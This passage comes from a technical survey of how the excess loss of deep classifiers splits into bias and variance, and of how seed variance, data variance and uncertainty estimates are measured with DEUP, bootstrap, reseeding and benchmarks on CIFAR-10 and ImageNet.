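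Like any calibration test, the check cannot detect errors that cancel within a group of inputs. If the models predict 0.7 for every input in a group where half have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.5, they pass despite an average bias of 0.102 nats.

There is some evidence that variance tracks bias in practice. *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models* (Chen et al.) reports that in ensembles of deep classifiers, the squared bias is approximately equal to the variance for individual examples that the ensemble classifies correctly. The paper shows this empirically across a variety of models and data sets, and proves that such an alignment follows if the models are well calibrated. Where the alignment holds, disagreement between models would also be a usable guide to the bias. This doesn't justify the reading in general, since the equality covers only correctly classified examples, and the models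 that all predict 0.9 when p = 0.7 are not calibrated.

### Predicting the excess loss directly

Lahlou and colleagues avoid disagreement as the measure and estimate the excess loss itself. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), works in three steps when a held-out set is available:

1. Compute the trained model's loss on each held-out example.
2. Train a second model, the error predictor, to predict that loss from the input.
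3. Subtract an estimate of the noise at that input.

In the main example, a good error predictor learns the average loss of 0.765 nats. Subtracting the true noise of 0.611 nats leaves 0.154 nats, which is the bias the ensemble missed. This result describes a single trained model, so DEUP also avoids the objection that variance is a property of the training procedure.

The losses have to come from examples outside the training set, because training losses are usually too low. This is difficult in active learning, where labels are too scarce to set many aside. Lahlou and colleagues therefore record the loss on each newly labelled example before adding it to the training set. Since the main model keeps changing, they also give the error predictor features that describe the current training data, such as the density of the data around the input and the variance of an auxiliary model's predictions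 there. The error predictor can then use variance as a clue to the excess loss, and it learns from observed losses how much weight to give it.

The third step depends on what is known about the noise. Lahlou and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If the outcome is deterministic, the noise is zero and the predicted loss is already the excess loss.
- If the same input can be measured repeatedly, the spread of the outcomes gives the noise. Their formula for this covers the squared error, where the sample variance is an unbiased estimate even with two measurements. The entropy needed for the cross-entropy requires more labels per input.
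- If the noise is unknown, they set it to zero and use the whole predicted loss as a pessimistic estimate. This is suitable for ranking inputs only if the noise varies little between them.

A poor noise estimate can undo the benefit. In the main example, subtracting the plug-in estimate of 0.325 nats would give an excess loss of 0.440 nats, nearly three times the true value. Setting the noise to zero would give 0.765 nats, five times the true value.

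Their test on image classifiers falls under the third case. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each method's uncertainty ranked the losses on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the training classes. DEUP's rank correlation with the loss was 0.43, versus 0.38 for a deep ensemble. The two methods did equally well at telling the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. The experiment shows that DEUP can predict a model's loss somewhat better than disagreement does, but because the researchers ignored the noise, it doesn't test whether DEUP can separate bias from noise.

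DEUP also needs a lot of held-out data. In the main example, the loss on a single label has a standard deviation of about 1 nat, while the excess loss is only 0.154 nats. Estimating the average loss to within a standard error of 0.05 nats takes about 400 labels at inputs where the model behaves similarly, and the error predictor has to learn which inputs those are.

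## Estimating the variance by retraining, resampling and reseeding

The variance term is an average over every model that a training procedure could produce, so calculating it exactly would take unlimited training sets and seeds. Researchers usually have one training set and enough computing power to train between five and a few hundred models, so their estimates depend on how many models they train and what they vary between them.

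### The log-sum-exp estimator

Suppose that M trained models have logits z₁, ..., z_M at some input. Replacing the expectations in the logit formula for the variance with sample averages gives

estimate = (1/M) Σ LSE(zᵢ) − LSE((1/M) Σ zᵢ).

Gruber and Buettner use this estimator in all their experiments. Averaging it over test inputs gives the average variance for a data set.

They note that the estimate is too low on average, though the bias shrinks toward zero as the number of models grows. The average logits of M models still vary from one batch of models to the next, and because LSE is convex, this variation raises the average value of the term we subtract. On average, the estimate falls short by exactly the variance term of a classifier that averages the logits of M models, which is roughly 1/M of the variance of a single model.

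In the worked example with predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, the variance is 0.112 nats. Two training runs give the same model half of the time, which makes the estimate zero, and otherwise the estimate is 0.112, so it averages 0.056. The average rises to 0.089 with five runs and 0.100 with ten. Multiplying by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of runs, is the usual correction for a sample variance, and it brings all three averages to within 0.001 of the true variance.

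This correction can't fix an estimate that depends on rare, extreme predictions. Suppose that 99% of training runs give label 1 a probability of 0.9, but 1% fail and give it 0.000001. The variance is then 0.12 nats. About 90% of ten-run batches contain no failure, so their estimate is zero. If a batch contains one failure, the estimate is 1.04 nats, almost nine times the true value.

Saving probabilities instead of logits makes the problem worse, because rounding can turn a tiny probability into exactly zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Replacing the zeros with a small number makes the estimate finite, but the number chosen then determines the result. For example, with two labels, if one model gives the first label a probability of 1 and another gives it 0, the variance is 2.76 nats when the zeros are replaced with 0.001 and 6.2 nats when they are replaced with 0.000001.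 Working from the logits avoids the rounding.

### Separating data variance from seed variance

To separate the effect of the training set from that of the seed, let D be the training set and let E[z | D] be the average logits over all seeds for that training set. Then subtract and add the average of LSE(E[z | D]) in the formula for the variance:

variance = {E[LSE(z)] − E[LSE(E[z | D])]} + {E[LSE(E[z | D])] − LSE(E[z])}.

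The first pair of braces contains the seed variance. It is the variance among models that share a training set, averaged over training sets. The second pair contains the data variance. Averaging E[z | D] over training sets gives E[z], so this is the ordinary variance formula applied to seed-averaged models, one for each training set. If c_D is the central prediction for training set D, the softmax of E[z | D], the same equation in terms of KL divergences is

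variance = E[KL(c_D || q)] + E[KL(c || c_D)],

where the seed variance comes first and the data variance second.

The squared-error version is the law of total variance. Gupta and colleagues extended it to all Bregman divergences, and Gruber and Buettner proved a version based on the Bregman information, which gives the logit form above. Adlam and colleagues' proof closely follows the squared-error derivation. They expand the divergence from c to q through c_D, and the resulting cross term vanishes because c_D is the average of the models for D in the dual space.

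The seed variance also includes any interaction between the seed and the data. Suppose that training set A gives a prediction of 0.9 with one seed and 0.5 with another, and that training set B gives the same two predictions with the seeds swapped. Changing the training set then changes the prediction as much as changing the seed does. But the seed-averaged prediction is the same for both training sets, so under the law, the whole 0.112 nats counts as seed variance.

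The random choices that make up the seed seem to interact in this way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* varied the initial weights and the data order separately, with five runs of a 300-million-parameter language model for each option. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had acted independently, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the result is consistent with earlier findings, cited in the paper, that a small instability is enough to produce most of the variation between runs.

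Estimating the data variance and the seed variance separately requires several training sets and several seeds for each. With only S seeds per training set, the seed-averaged predictions still vary with the seeds, so the estimate of the data variance includes about 1/S of the seed variance.

### What a single training set leaves out

Most benchmarks provide one training set, and the simplest procedure is to train on it repeatedly with different seeds. As the number of seeds grows, the variance estimate approaches the seed variance for that training set. The estimated bias approaches KL(p || c_D), because c_D replaces the central prediction c.

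To find out how far this bias is from the true one, we can apply the basic decomposition of the excess loss to the seed-averaged predictions c_D instead of the individual predictions q:

E[KL(p || c_D)] = KL(p || c) + E[KL(c || c_D)].

The last term is the data variance. So on average over training sets, reseeding overstates the bias by exactly the data variance, and by the law of total variance it understates the variance by the same amount. Gupta et al. and Adlam et al. both prove this. The two errors cancel in the total, so comparing the sum of the estimated terms with the measured loss does not reveal them. Training with more seeds does not remove them.

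For example, suppose the true probability is 0.7, and the model predicts 0.9 when trained on set A and 0.5 when trained on set B, whatever the seed.

| | Bias (nats) | Variance (nats) | Bias plus variance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseeding on A | 0.154 | 0 | 0.154 |
| Reseeding on B | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082 |
| Average of the two | 0.118 | 0 | 0.118 |
| True values | 0.006 | 0.112 | 0.118 |

A researcher with either training set would conclude that all of the excess loss is systematic error, when almost all of it is variance.

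The result holds only on average, and a particular training set can give an error in the other direction. If p were 0.5, the true bias would be 0.144 nats, but reseeding on B would estimate it as zero because B's models happen to be exactly right.

The same reasoning applies to anything else that stays fixed between models. Some theoretical work on bias and variance keeps the training inputs fixed and redraws only their labels. Yang and colleagues point out that this tends to give a larger bias and a smaller variance than redrawing both. (They state the reverse later in the same paper, but the identity rules that out on average.)

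A variance estimate includes the variance due to the training data only if the models are trained on different data. The table compares plain reseeding with ways to get such models from one data set.

| Procedure | Models trained | What stays fixed | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint splits | N for each split, so kN for k splits | The pool of examples that each split divides | Each model sees only 1/N of the data |
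| Bootstrap | B | The training set that supplies the samples | Samples contain duplicates and fewer distinct examples |
| Iterated bootstrap | B + B² | The same training set | Second-layer samples have even fewer distinct examples |
| Reseeding | M | Every training example | The data variance is missing |

### Disjoint splits

Yang and colleagues estimate the variance term as follows:

1. Divide the training set at random into N parts that don't overlap.
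2. Train one model on each part and record its predictions on the test inputs.
3. Repeat with new random divisions until there are k of them.
4. Compute the normalised geometric mean of all kN predictions, and average the KL divergence from it to each prediction.

The last step gives the same number as the log-sum-exp estimator. They then subtract the variance from the average test loss and call the remainder the bias, so any variance the estimate misses is counted as bias. For the cross-entropy, they split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into five parts of 10,000 and did this four times, which takes 20 networks for each width they studied.

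Models from one division share no training examples, as if someone had collected new data for each. But the procedure measures the variance of training on 10,000 images, and users want the variance of training on 50,000. By the 1/(2n) rule, a simple model has five times as much variance with a fifth of the data. Neural networks need not follow that rule, so no factor reliably converts the result. Larger parts reduce this distortion but leave fewer models. Gupta and colleagues add that a smaller training set may call for a smaller network, which would make the measured variance even less relevant to the original network.

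Repeating the division makes the estimate more stable, but it can't remove all of the downward bias. Suppose we divide a training set of 50 coin tosses into five groups of ten. However we shuffle the tosses, the five fractions of heads average to the fraction in the whole set. Their mean squared distance from that value is therefore, on average, four fifths of the true variance, whether we use one division or a hundred. Repeating the division reduces only the shortfall in the seed variance, from about one fifth with five models to one twentieth with 20.

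When Yang and colleagues went from one division to four, the estimated variance rose and the estimated bias fell, although the curves kept their shapes. They conclude that their cross-entropy estimator understates the variance and overstates the bias.

For the squared error, they avoid the problem by computing an ordinary sample variance within each division, with N − 1 in the denominator, and averaging over divisions. This estimator is unbiased for the smaller training size. It was also fairly stable, as estimates from two separate parts of the data differed by 3% for the variance and 0.6% for the bias. A similar approach should work approximately for the cross-entropy. Applying the log-sum-exp estimator within each division, multiplying by N/(N − 1) and then averaging removes most of the downward bias as long as the models don't disagree too strongly.

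### The bootstrap and the iterated bootstrap

The bootstrap keeps each training set at full size by drawing n examples at random, with replacement, from the n in the original training set. One model is trained on each of B such samples. The original training set stands in for the unknown source of the data, and the bootstrap samples stand in for other training sets that the source could have supplied.

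On average, a bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples in the original set, and the rest of the sample is duplicates. The duplicates do no harm when estimating a simple statistic such as a fraction of heads, but a neural network may learn noticeably less from 31,600 distinct images and their copies than from 50,000 distinct images.

Gupta and colleagues correct the bootstrap estimate by adding a second layer of resampling. They draw B samples from the training set, then B further samples from each of those, and estimate the bias or variance at both levels. The correction assumes that a bootstrap sample is related to the training set roughly as the training set is related to its source. If the first layer gives a variance of 0.08 nats and the second gives 0.06 on average, resampling has lowered the estimate by a quarter. The first layer presumably suffered the same proportional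 reduction, so the corrected estimate is 0.08 × (0.08/0.06), or 0.107 nats.

With B = 10, the method requires training 110 models, and more if each prediction comes from an ensemble. Each second-layer sample contains only about 47% of the original examples. The correction assumes that the second resampling distorts the result by the same factor as the first, which may not hold for a network whose behaviour changes sharply with the amount of data.

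### A comparison on CIFAR-10

Testing these methods requires a case where the true bias and variance are known. Gupta and colleagues created two by splitting CIFAR-10 into separate training sets, 50 sets of 1,000 images in one experiment and 20 sets of 2,500 in the other, and training wide residual networks on them. The disagreement between networks trained on different sets gives the variance for that training size, but underestimates it by about 2% with 50 sets and 5% with 20. They compared these values with estimates that used one set at a time, either by reseeding or by the bootstrap.

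The bootstrap was significantly more accurate than reseeding for both set sizes, but both methods understated the variance and overstated the bias in every comparison. The bootstrap estimated the bias more accurately than the variance, so Gupta and colleagues suggest estimating the variance as the total error minus the bootstrapped bias.

There are no true values to compare the estimates with on the full training set. Gupta and colleagues think that the bias probably exceeds the variance there, because the gap between the two was wider with 2,500 images than with 1,000. The full set has 50,000 images, so this is a long extrapolation. Each test image also has only one label, so their estimate of the bias includes the noise. In a separate experiment on 20 pieces of CIFAR-100, the estimates began to settle only with ten or more pieces.

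Gruber and Buettner ran a similar check on a simulated task, using 64 fresh training sets as the standard. They judged the bootstrap and a deep ensemble, each using a single training set, to be practical approximations to the true variance. But they compared the methods only by mapping the variance over a simple input space, so their results don't give an error rate that applies to other tasks.

### The reference-distribution experiment

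Jiménez and colleagues propose testing epistemic estimates against a reference distribution of predictions over both new training sets and new seeds. For their simulated regression problem with the oscillating function, they approximated this distribution by training ten networks on each of 20 new training sets. They compared the variance of the predicted means across these 200 networks with the variance within a deep ensemble of ten networks that shared a training set. They also tested a bootstrap ensemble, whose members were each trained on a sample 60% as large as the training set.

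| Training examples | Variance of the reference distribution | Variance within the deep ensemble | Variance within the bootstrap ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The deep ensemble recovered about a sixth of the variance with 100 examples and less than a third with 500. The bootstrap did no better, even though its members were trained on different data. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the deep ensemble's shortfall to its omission of data variance, and report that its estimates came much closer to the reference after they removed that component.

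The absence of data variance may not be the whole explanation. The paper reports that the seed component was larger than the data component at almost every input, so an ensemble that captured all of the seed variance should have recovered more than half of the total, unless a few inputs with very large data variance dominated the average. Differences in training may also have contributed, since the reference networks had 500 passes through the data, while the paper lists 50, 250 and 500 passes for the ensembles.

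In a second experiment, Jiménez and colleagues divided about 1.2 million New York taxi rides into 100 disjoint sets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 500 reference networks. Their averages imply a total variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seed and 0.0033 from the data. A deep ensemble trained on one percent of the rides, the same amount as each reference network, gave a variance of 0.0083, which is 86% of the seed component and 64% of the total.

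These experiments measure ordinary variances for regression, not the variance term of the cross-entropy. The law of total variance applies to both, so a same-data ensemble also leaves out the data variance in classification, but the proportions could differ.

### Is the seed or the data more important?

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the proportions for classifiers, using the ensemble mutual information instead of the variance term. They first derive an approximation for the Bayesian mutual information with n training examples:

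mutual information ≈ (1/2n) Σ σ²(y) / p(y).

Here σ²(y)/n is approximately the variance of the predicted probability of label y. For a coin, σ²(y) is p(1 − p) for both labels, and the formula reduces to 1/(2n), as it did for the variance term. Jain and Bates prove that a bootstrap estimate converges to the same value as the Bayesian estimate, so the bootstrap can approximate the Bayesian quantity without a prior or a posterior.

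Their version of the bootstrap gives each training example a random weight instead of drawing examples with replacement. Every example stays in the training set, which they expect to suit neural networks better. They split the resulting mutual information into a seed component and a data component. The seed component is the mutual information among networks trained with the same example weights, averaged over sets of example weights, and the data component is the remainder.

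For each task they trained an ordinary deep ensemble of B networks, drew B sets of weights and trained B networks on each set. This takes 110 networks when B = 10 and 20 when B = 4. There were four tasks:

- CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 image classifier trained from scratch.
- ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, with the same type of network.
- Benign and malignant skin lesions, with a small network trained on features from an existing image model.
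- AG News, which asks for the topic of a news article, with a small pretrained language model, TinyBERT, that they fine-tuned.

The ratios in the table are slopes of lines fitted through the origin across the test inputs.

| Task | Training examples | B | Data component relative to seed component | Same-data ensemble relative to seed component | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
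| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed component was larger in all four tasks, and the same-data ensemble captured most of it. Adding the two components suggests that the ensemble recovered between 54% (skin lesions) and 78% (CIFAR-10) of the bootstrap total.

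Using so few seeds probably inflates the estimate of the data component. The estimate includes about 1/B of the seed component, so subtracting 1/B from each ratio roughly corrects for this. The correction lowers the ratios to about 0.11 for CIFAR-10, 0.25 for ImageNet, 0.45 for skin lesions and 0.32 for AG News, which strengthens the paper's conclusion.

Other features of the experiment work in the opposite direction. The bootstrap understated the total variance when Gupta and colleagues could check its estimate, and random weights on the training examples may understate the data variance even more. If a network can fit every training label almost perfectly, it nearly minimises the weighted loss for any set of weights, so changing the weights may have little effect. The CIFAR-10 networks were also far from fully trained, with only 15 passes through the data and an average accuracy of 83%.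 Longer training could change the balance between the components.

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the truth and that the data identify a single best set of parameters. Under those assumptions, a training procedure that finds the best parameters gives the same model with every seed. The seed component is then zero, and the estimator consists entirely of the data component, which a deep ensemble leaves out. This conflicts with Jain and Bates's argument that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger part of an estimator that converges to the Bayesian answer. They acknowledge that the assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. The measured proportions don't depend on the theorem, which is needed only to interpret them in Bayesian terms.

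In a further experiment, Jain and Bates tried to avoid retraining. They trained one small network on images of handwritten digits and simulated 100 bootstrap models using influence functions, which approximate how the parameters would change if a training example had a different weight. The estimates correlated with those from dropout, which switches off random units during prediction, but were about ten times smaller. The suggested reason is that a single trained network contains no information about the effect of the seed.

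### When a same-data ensemble is adequate

A same-data ensemble is often good enough for ranking inputs by their variance. Its estimates had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 with the seed component in the classification tasks, and Jiménez and colleagues found a strong correlation between the seed and data components in their simulated problem. If both components are large at the same inputs, leaving one out doesn't change the order much.

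The size of the variance is harder to estimate. The ensemble recovered roughly half to four fifths of the estimated total variance in the four classification tasks and the taxi data, but less than a third in the simulated regression. An ensemble is therefore adequate for estimating the size only when there is evidence that the seed variance dominates for the given model and data. It is a poor basis for estimating the bias, because all the data variance it misses is added to the bias estimate, and the bias itself may be small.

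Reseeding doesn't help estimate the variance of some models. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so every seed leads to the same model if training runs to completion. Its seed variance is zero and its variance term is all data variance, however small the training set is.

The relative sizes of the seed and data components also don't determine whether a bigger ensemble or more data would reduce uncertainty more. Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may, because the seed component is larger, but more data can reduce both components. In the simulated regression of Jiménez and colleagues, both fell as the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples. More data can also reduce estimation bias, which neither component measures.

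Training five networks on each of four disjoint quarters of the data, 20 networks in all, gives a rough estimate of both variance components for a particular problem. If the data component is small even with a quarter of the data, a same-data ensemble probably misses little of the variance on the full set, although the balance between the components could shift as the training set grows.

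## Tests of the two readings on images and shifted data

Nobody can observe a model's epistemic uncertainty, so no experiment can compare an estimate of it with the true value. Mucsányi and colleagues define the true epistemic uncertainty at an input as the variance term over fresh training sets, but they set this definition aside because the term is impossible to obtain in practice or too noisy to approximate. Like most researchers in the field, they instead use proxies, which are tasks an estimate should do well on if it measures what its name suggests.

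| Proxy task | What should happen if the estimate is good | What else affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Epistemic estimates are higher on inputs unlike the training data | Unfamiliar inputs may also be ambiguous, or may be easy to classify |
| Rejecting likely errors | Accuracy rises as the system sets aside the most uncertain inputs | Noise, bias and variance all cause errors |
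| Matching annotators | Aleatoric estimates are higher where people disagree | Annotators can be careless or lack knowledge |
| Choosing examples to label | Labels at inputs with high epistemic estimates improve the model most | A label also changes predictions at other inputs |

Researchers usually score the detection task with the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty estimate than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An estimate can score well without measuring epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a blur makes photographs of cats and dogs impossible to tell apart. A model that outputs the true label probabilities would predict 0.5 for every blurred photograph and nearly 0 or 1 for every sharp one. The entropy of its predictions would detect the blur with an AUROC of 1, although the model would have no epistemic uncertainty.

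Error rejection is even less specific, because a cautious system should also decline to answer when the label is pure chance and there is nothing left to learn. Annotator disagreement comes closest to its target, because repeated labels give an estimate of p. But this is the p of those annotators, and the networks normally train on single labels collected in another way.

### Rejecting corrupted images by their variance

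Gruber and Buettner tested the variance term on artificially damaged images. Their test sets, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, contain copies of ordinary test images with corruptions such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. (ImageNet is a much larger collection than CIFAR-10, with 1,000 classes.) The system decides which images to classify as follows:

1. Train an ensemble and compute its variance on each image of an uncorrupted validation set, with the log-sum-exp estimator.
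2. Choose a threshold, for example the value that 90% of the validation images stay below.
3. Compute the variance for each new image. Reject the image if its variance is above the threshold, and classify it otherwise.

The threshold fixes the share of ordinary images that the system rejects by mistake, here 10%, and setting it requires no corrupted images. A single network classifies the images and the ensemble only measures the variance, so the higher accuracy of ensembles can't affect the comparison. Gruber and Buettner used ten ResNet-20 networks with different initial weights for CIFAR-10 and ten pretrained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet.

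On severely corrupted images, the accuracy of the accepted predictions matched the accuracy on the validation set once the variance threshold rejected about 7% of ordinary images. With the single network's confidence (the probability of its top label) in place of the variance, the threshold had to reject about 14%. The caption does not name the data set, but these results almost certainly come from CIFAR-10, because the appendix presents a CIFAR-10 plot as the counterpart of the same figure. Both percentages count ordinary images, and the system must reject a much larger share of the corrupted images for accuracy to recover.

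On ImageNet, the variance had an advantage over confidence scores at strict thresholds. The accuracy of the predictions it accepted depended little on the type or severity of the corruption, whereas accuracy with confidence scores fell as the severity increased.

These experiments compared the variance only with confidence, and the confidence came from one network while the variance came from ten. The ensemble's averaged confidence, entropy or mutual information might have done just as well as the variance. Gruber and Buettner leave a comparison with the best existing methods to future work.

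They also tried test-time augmentation, which needs only one network. It feeds the network 20 randomly cropped and flipped copies of an image and computes the variance of the predictions. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, so the extra networks can't fully explain the improvement. But this variance measures sensitivity to cropping and flipping, not to retraining. Its success suggests that several kinds of instability can flag damaged images, which makes the experiment weaker evidence that the variance term measures ignorance in particular.

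The procedure also relies on unfamiliar inputs having high variance. In two further simulations, with a circular and a straight boundary between classes, a small neural network had its lowest variance around the boundary. This is surprising because the factor c(1 − c) in the approximation to the variance term is largest there, so the logits must have varied much less than elsewhere. Gruber and Buettner suggest that examples of both classes constrain the logits near the boundary, while in a region with only one class, nothing in training determines how large the logits become. The highest variance still occurred where the boundary extended beyond the data. They conjecture that most images lie near boundaries that are open in many directions, which would explain why the method works on images.

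### How much of the added loss is variance

Rejecting an image requires only a sign that its loss is likely to be high, whatever the cause. Yang and colleagues measured two causes, bias and variance, on CIFAR-10-C, using 15 types of corruption and ResNet-34 networks of many widths, each trained on half of CIFAR-10. Both were higher than on the ordinary test images, but most of the added error was bias.

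This result is for the squared error, so the proportions may differ for the cross-entropy, which penalises confident disagreement more heavily. The squared-error estimate of the variance is unbiased, so the small number of networks does not explain the variance's small share. Each image has a single label, so the bias includes the noise, and some of its increase could be ambiguity that the corruption created.

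Yang and colleagues also found that deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance on both ordinary and corrupted images. They suggest that extra depth may help networks handle corruption. If so, the network with the lowest variance would be the wrong choice.

The two experiments are compatible because a measure can rank inputs correctly without giving the right size for their errors. In the invented example below, a photograph's label is certain, so there is no noise. The second column shows the probabilities that two equally likely training runs assign to the correct label.

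| Version of the photograph | Predictions for the correct label | Variance | Bias | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Light fog | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.067 | 0.241 | 0.308 |
| Heavy fog | 0.05 and 0.4 | 0.109 | 1.847 | 1.956 |

The variance ranks the three versions correctly, and a threshold of 0.05 nats would reject both foggy ones. But between light and heavy fog, the variance grows by a factor of 1.6 while the excess loss grows by a factor of more than six, so the variance's share of the excess loss falls from about a quarter to 6%. Adding the plug-in noise estimate doesn't fix this. For heavy fog, the average entropy of the two predictions is 0.436 nats, so the estimated total is 0.545 nats, little more than a quarter of the true expected loss.

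Even the ranking can fail, because the variance would be close to zero if both runs assigned a high probability to the same wrong class for the foggy photograph.

Mucsányi and colleagues provide some evidence on how often uncertainty estimates rank the bias correctly. They computed the bias term on ImageNet, using the annotators' label frequencies as p, and found that its rank correlation with the uncertainty estimate was at least 0.8 for most methods. Part of this correlation is almost automatic, because when the label is certain, the bias is −ln c(y), which is small whenever the models are confident and right. The correlations became weaker on corrupted ImageNet images but stronger on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so the ranking may be less reliable on some shifted data than on ordinary test data.

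### Whether the paired estimates measure different things

Mucsányi and colleagues designed their benchmark mainly to test whether existing methods can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One method was too unstable to run on ImageNet. Twelve methods, including deep ensembles of five networks, dropout and the Laplace approximation, produce a distribution of predictions for each input. The other seven output a single score.

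For these twelve methods, they used the plug-in noise estimate as the aleatoric part and the mutual information as the epistemic part. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. An image with a high value of one estimate nearly always has a high value of the other, so using both ranks images little better than using one.

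Replacing the mutual information with the variance term made little difference, and the correlations were similarly high on both data sets. The benchmark tests the estimates used in practice, which are rough approximations of the exact variance term. The ensemble members share a training set, so their estimate omits the variance due to the training data, and dropout and the Laplace approximation do not retrain the network.

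Some correlation is inevitable if networks have seen fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, as Mucsányi and colleagues report for ImageNet. To estimate how much, they compared the variance term with the annotators' entropy rather than with the plug-in estimate. The rank correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that correlations above 0.78 reflect a shortcoming of the estimates, not of the data. The difference is large, although the comparison probably understates the inevitable correlation, because annotators' entropies contain sampling error and many ties, which both tend to lower a correlation.

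The factor c(1 − c) in the approximation to the variance term suggests one reason why the two estimates rank images similarly. Suppose there are two labels and the logit difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 for every image. An image with c = 0.5 then has a variance term of 0.005 nats and an average entropy of about 0.69, while one with c = 0.98 has a variance term of 0.0004 and an average entropy of about 0.10. The two estimates rank all images in the same order, even though the logits vary equally for every image. For the coin, the logits varied more when p was close to 0 or 1, which cancelled the factor c(1 − c). In these networks the cancellation seems to be missing or incomplete. Mucsányi and colleagues offer the related explanation that both estimates come from the same logits, which limits how differently they can behave.

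They also tried to separate the estimates by mildly corrupting the images to add epistemic uncertainty. This lowered the correlations only slightly on ImageNet and did not separate the estimates at all on CIFAR-10.

Changing the amount of training data is a more direct test, because the noise in a fixed set of test images can't depend on it. The table gives average estimates on CIFAR-10 test images for networks trained on 10%, 50% and 100% of the training set. (In the original table of variance terms, the two column headings appear to be swapped, since the values under "epistemic" equal the average entropies given elsewhere in the paper. The rows here follow the definitions.)

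| Method | Estimate | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Variance term | 0.258 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Deep ensemble | Plug-in noise estimate | 0.235 | 0.103 | 0.084 |
| Dropout | Variance term | 0.131 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| Dropout | Plug-in noise estimate | 0.209 | 0.104 | 0.055 |
| Laplace approximation | Variance term | 0.211 | 0.123 | 0.077 |
| Laplace approximation | Plug-in noise estimate | 0.272 | 0.142 | 0.107 |

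The variance term shrinks with more data, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. But the supposedly irreducible part also shrinks, by 61% to 74%, and with dropout it falls by a larger proportion than the variance. A network trained on few examples spreads its probabilities over several labels, and the plug-in formula counts this spread as randomness in the labels. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that epistemic estimates on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, also change with the model's capacity.

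### Which estimate does better at which task

For the detection task, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet images with an equal number of images corrupted at the second of five severity levels. The best detector was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. It was the only method trained on corruptions of that severity. At the third level, ensembles did better than the Mahalanobis method, and at the two highest levels it did worse than an ordinary single network.

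Of the two standard estimates, the aleatoric one almost always detected corrupted images better, while the epistemic one matched annotators notably well. The variance term also had trouble detecting corruption. For a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, it did clearly worse than the average entropy. With dropout, it was about as good as the average entropy when corruption was mild, but did relatively worse as the corruption became more severe.

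Aleatoric estimates should detect corruption that makes images ambiguous, as in the example of the blurred cats and dogs. Such ambiguity could plausibly explain the result for severe corruption. But Mucsányi and colleagues treat the annotators' labels as still valid at the first two corruption levels, which assumes that people would see the same objects in the images. If they are right, ambiguity can't explain the result for mild corruption, and the estimates themselves are flawed.

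Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of a single network's for detecting errors on ordinary images. The deep ensemble's disagreement measures were among its worst at this task, as expected if many errors come from noise or from mistakes that the members share. For another method, the same measures worked as well as any, so the benchmark doesn't support a general rule for choosing a formula.

The most distinct pair of estimates in the benchmark, the Mahalanobis score and an ordinary network's uncertainty estimate, came from separate methods and had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was also nearly uncorrelated with annotators' entropy. Mucsányi and colleagues see more promise in combining specialised estimators like these than in splitting one distribution of predictions into two parts.

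Results on small images often failed to carry over to ImageNet. For nine of the 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of less than 0.5 with the ranking on ImageNet, and for matching annotators the correlation was only 0.08. On ImageNet, the estimates flagged errors almost equally well at every level of corruption, even when accuracy had dropped below 25%, whereas on CIFAR-10 they got worse as accuracy fell. The 7% figure and the bias measurements of Yang and colleagues both come from CIFAR-10, so they may not hold on ImageNet.

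### Evidence from 2026

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for uncertainty estimation and a new benchmark built with it. Its ensemble results use entropy and mutual information, so they are more directly relevant to the usual epistemic estimate than to the variance term.

A single ordinary network was again highly competitive at rejecting errors on ImageNet. But deep ensembles clearly outperformed it at detecting unfamiliar images, which came from other collections and included close-up textures and wildlife photographs. Some credal methods, which predict a set of plausible label distributions instead of one, also outperformed it. This supports the epistemic reading better than the corruption tests do, because these images differ from the training data in content and not just in quality. However, the ensembles' advantage over a single network does not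 show that their disagreement detects unfamiliar images better than their entropy.

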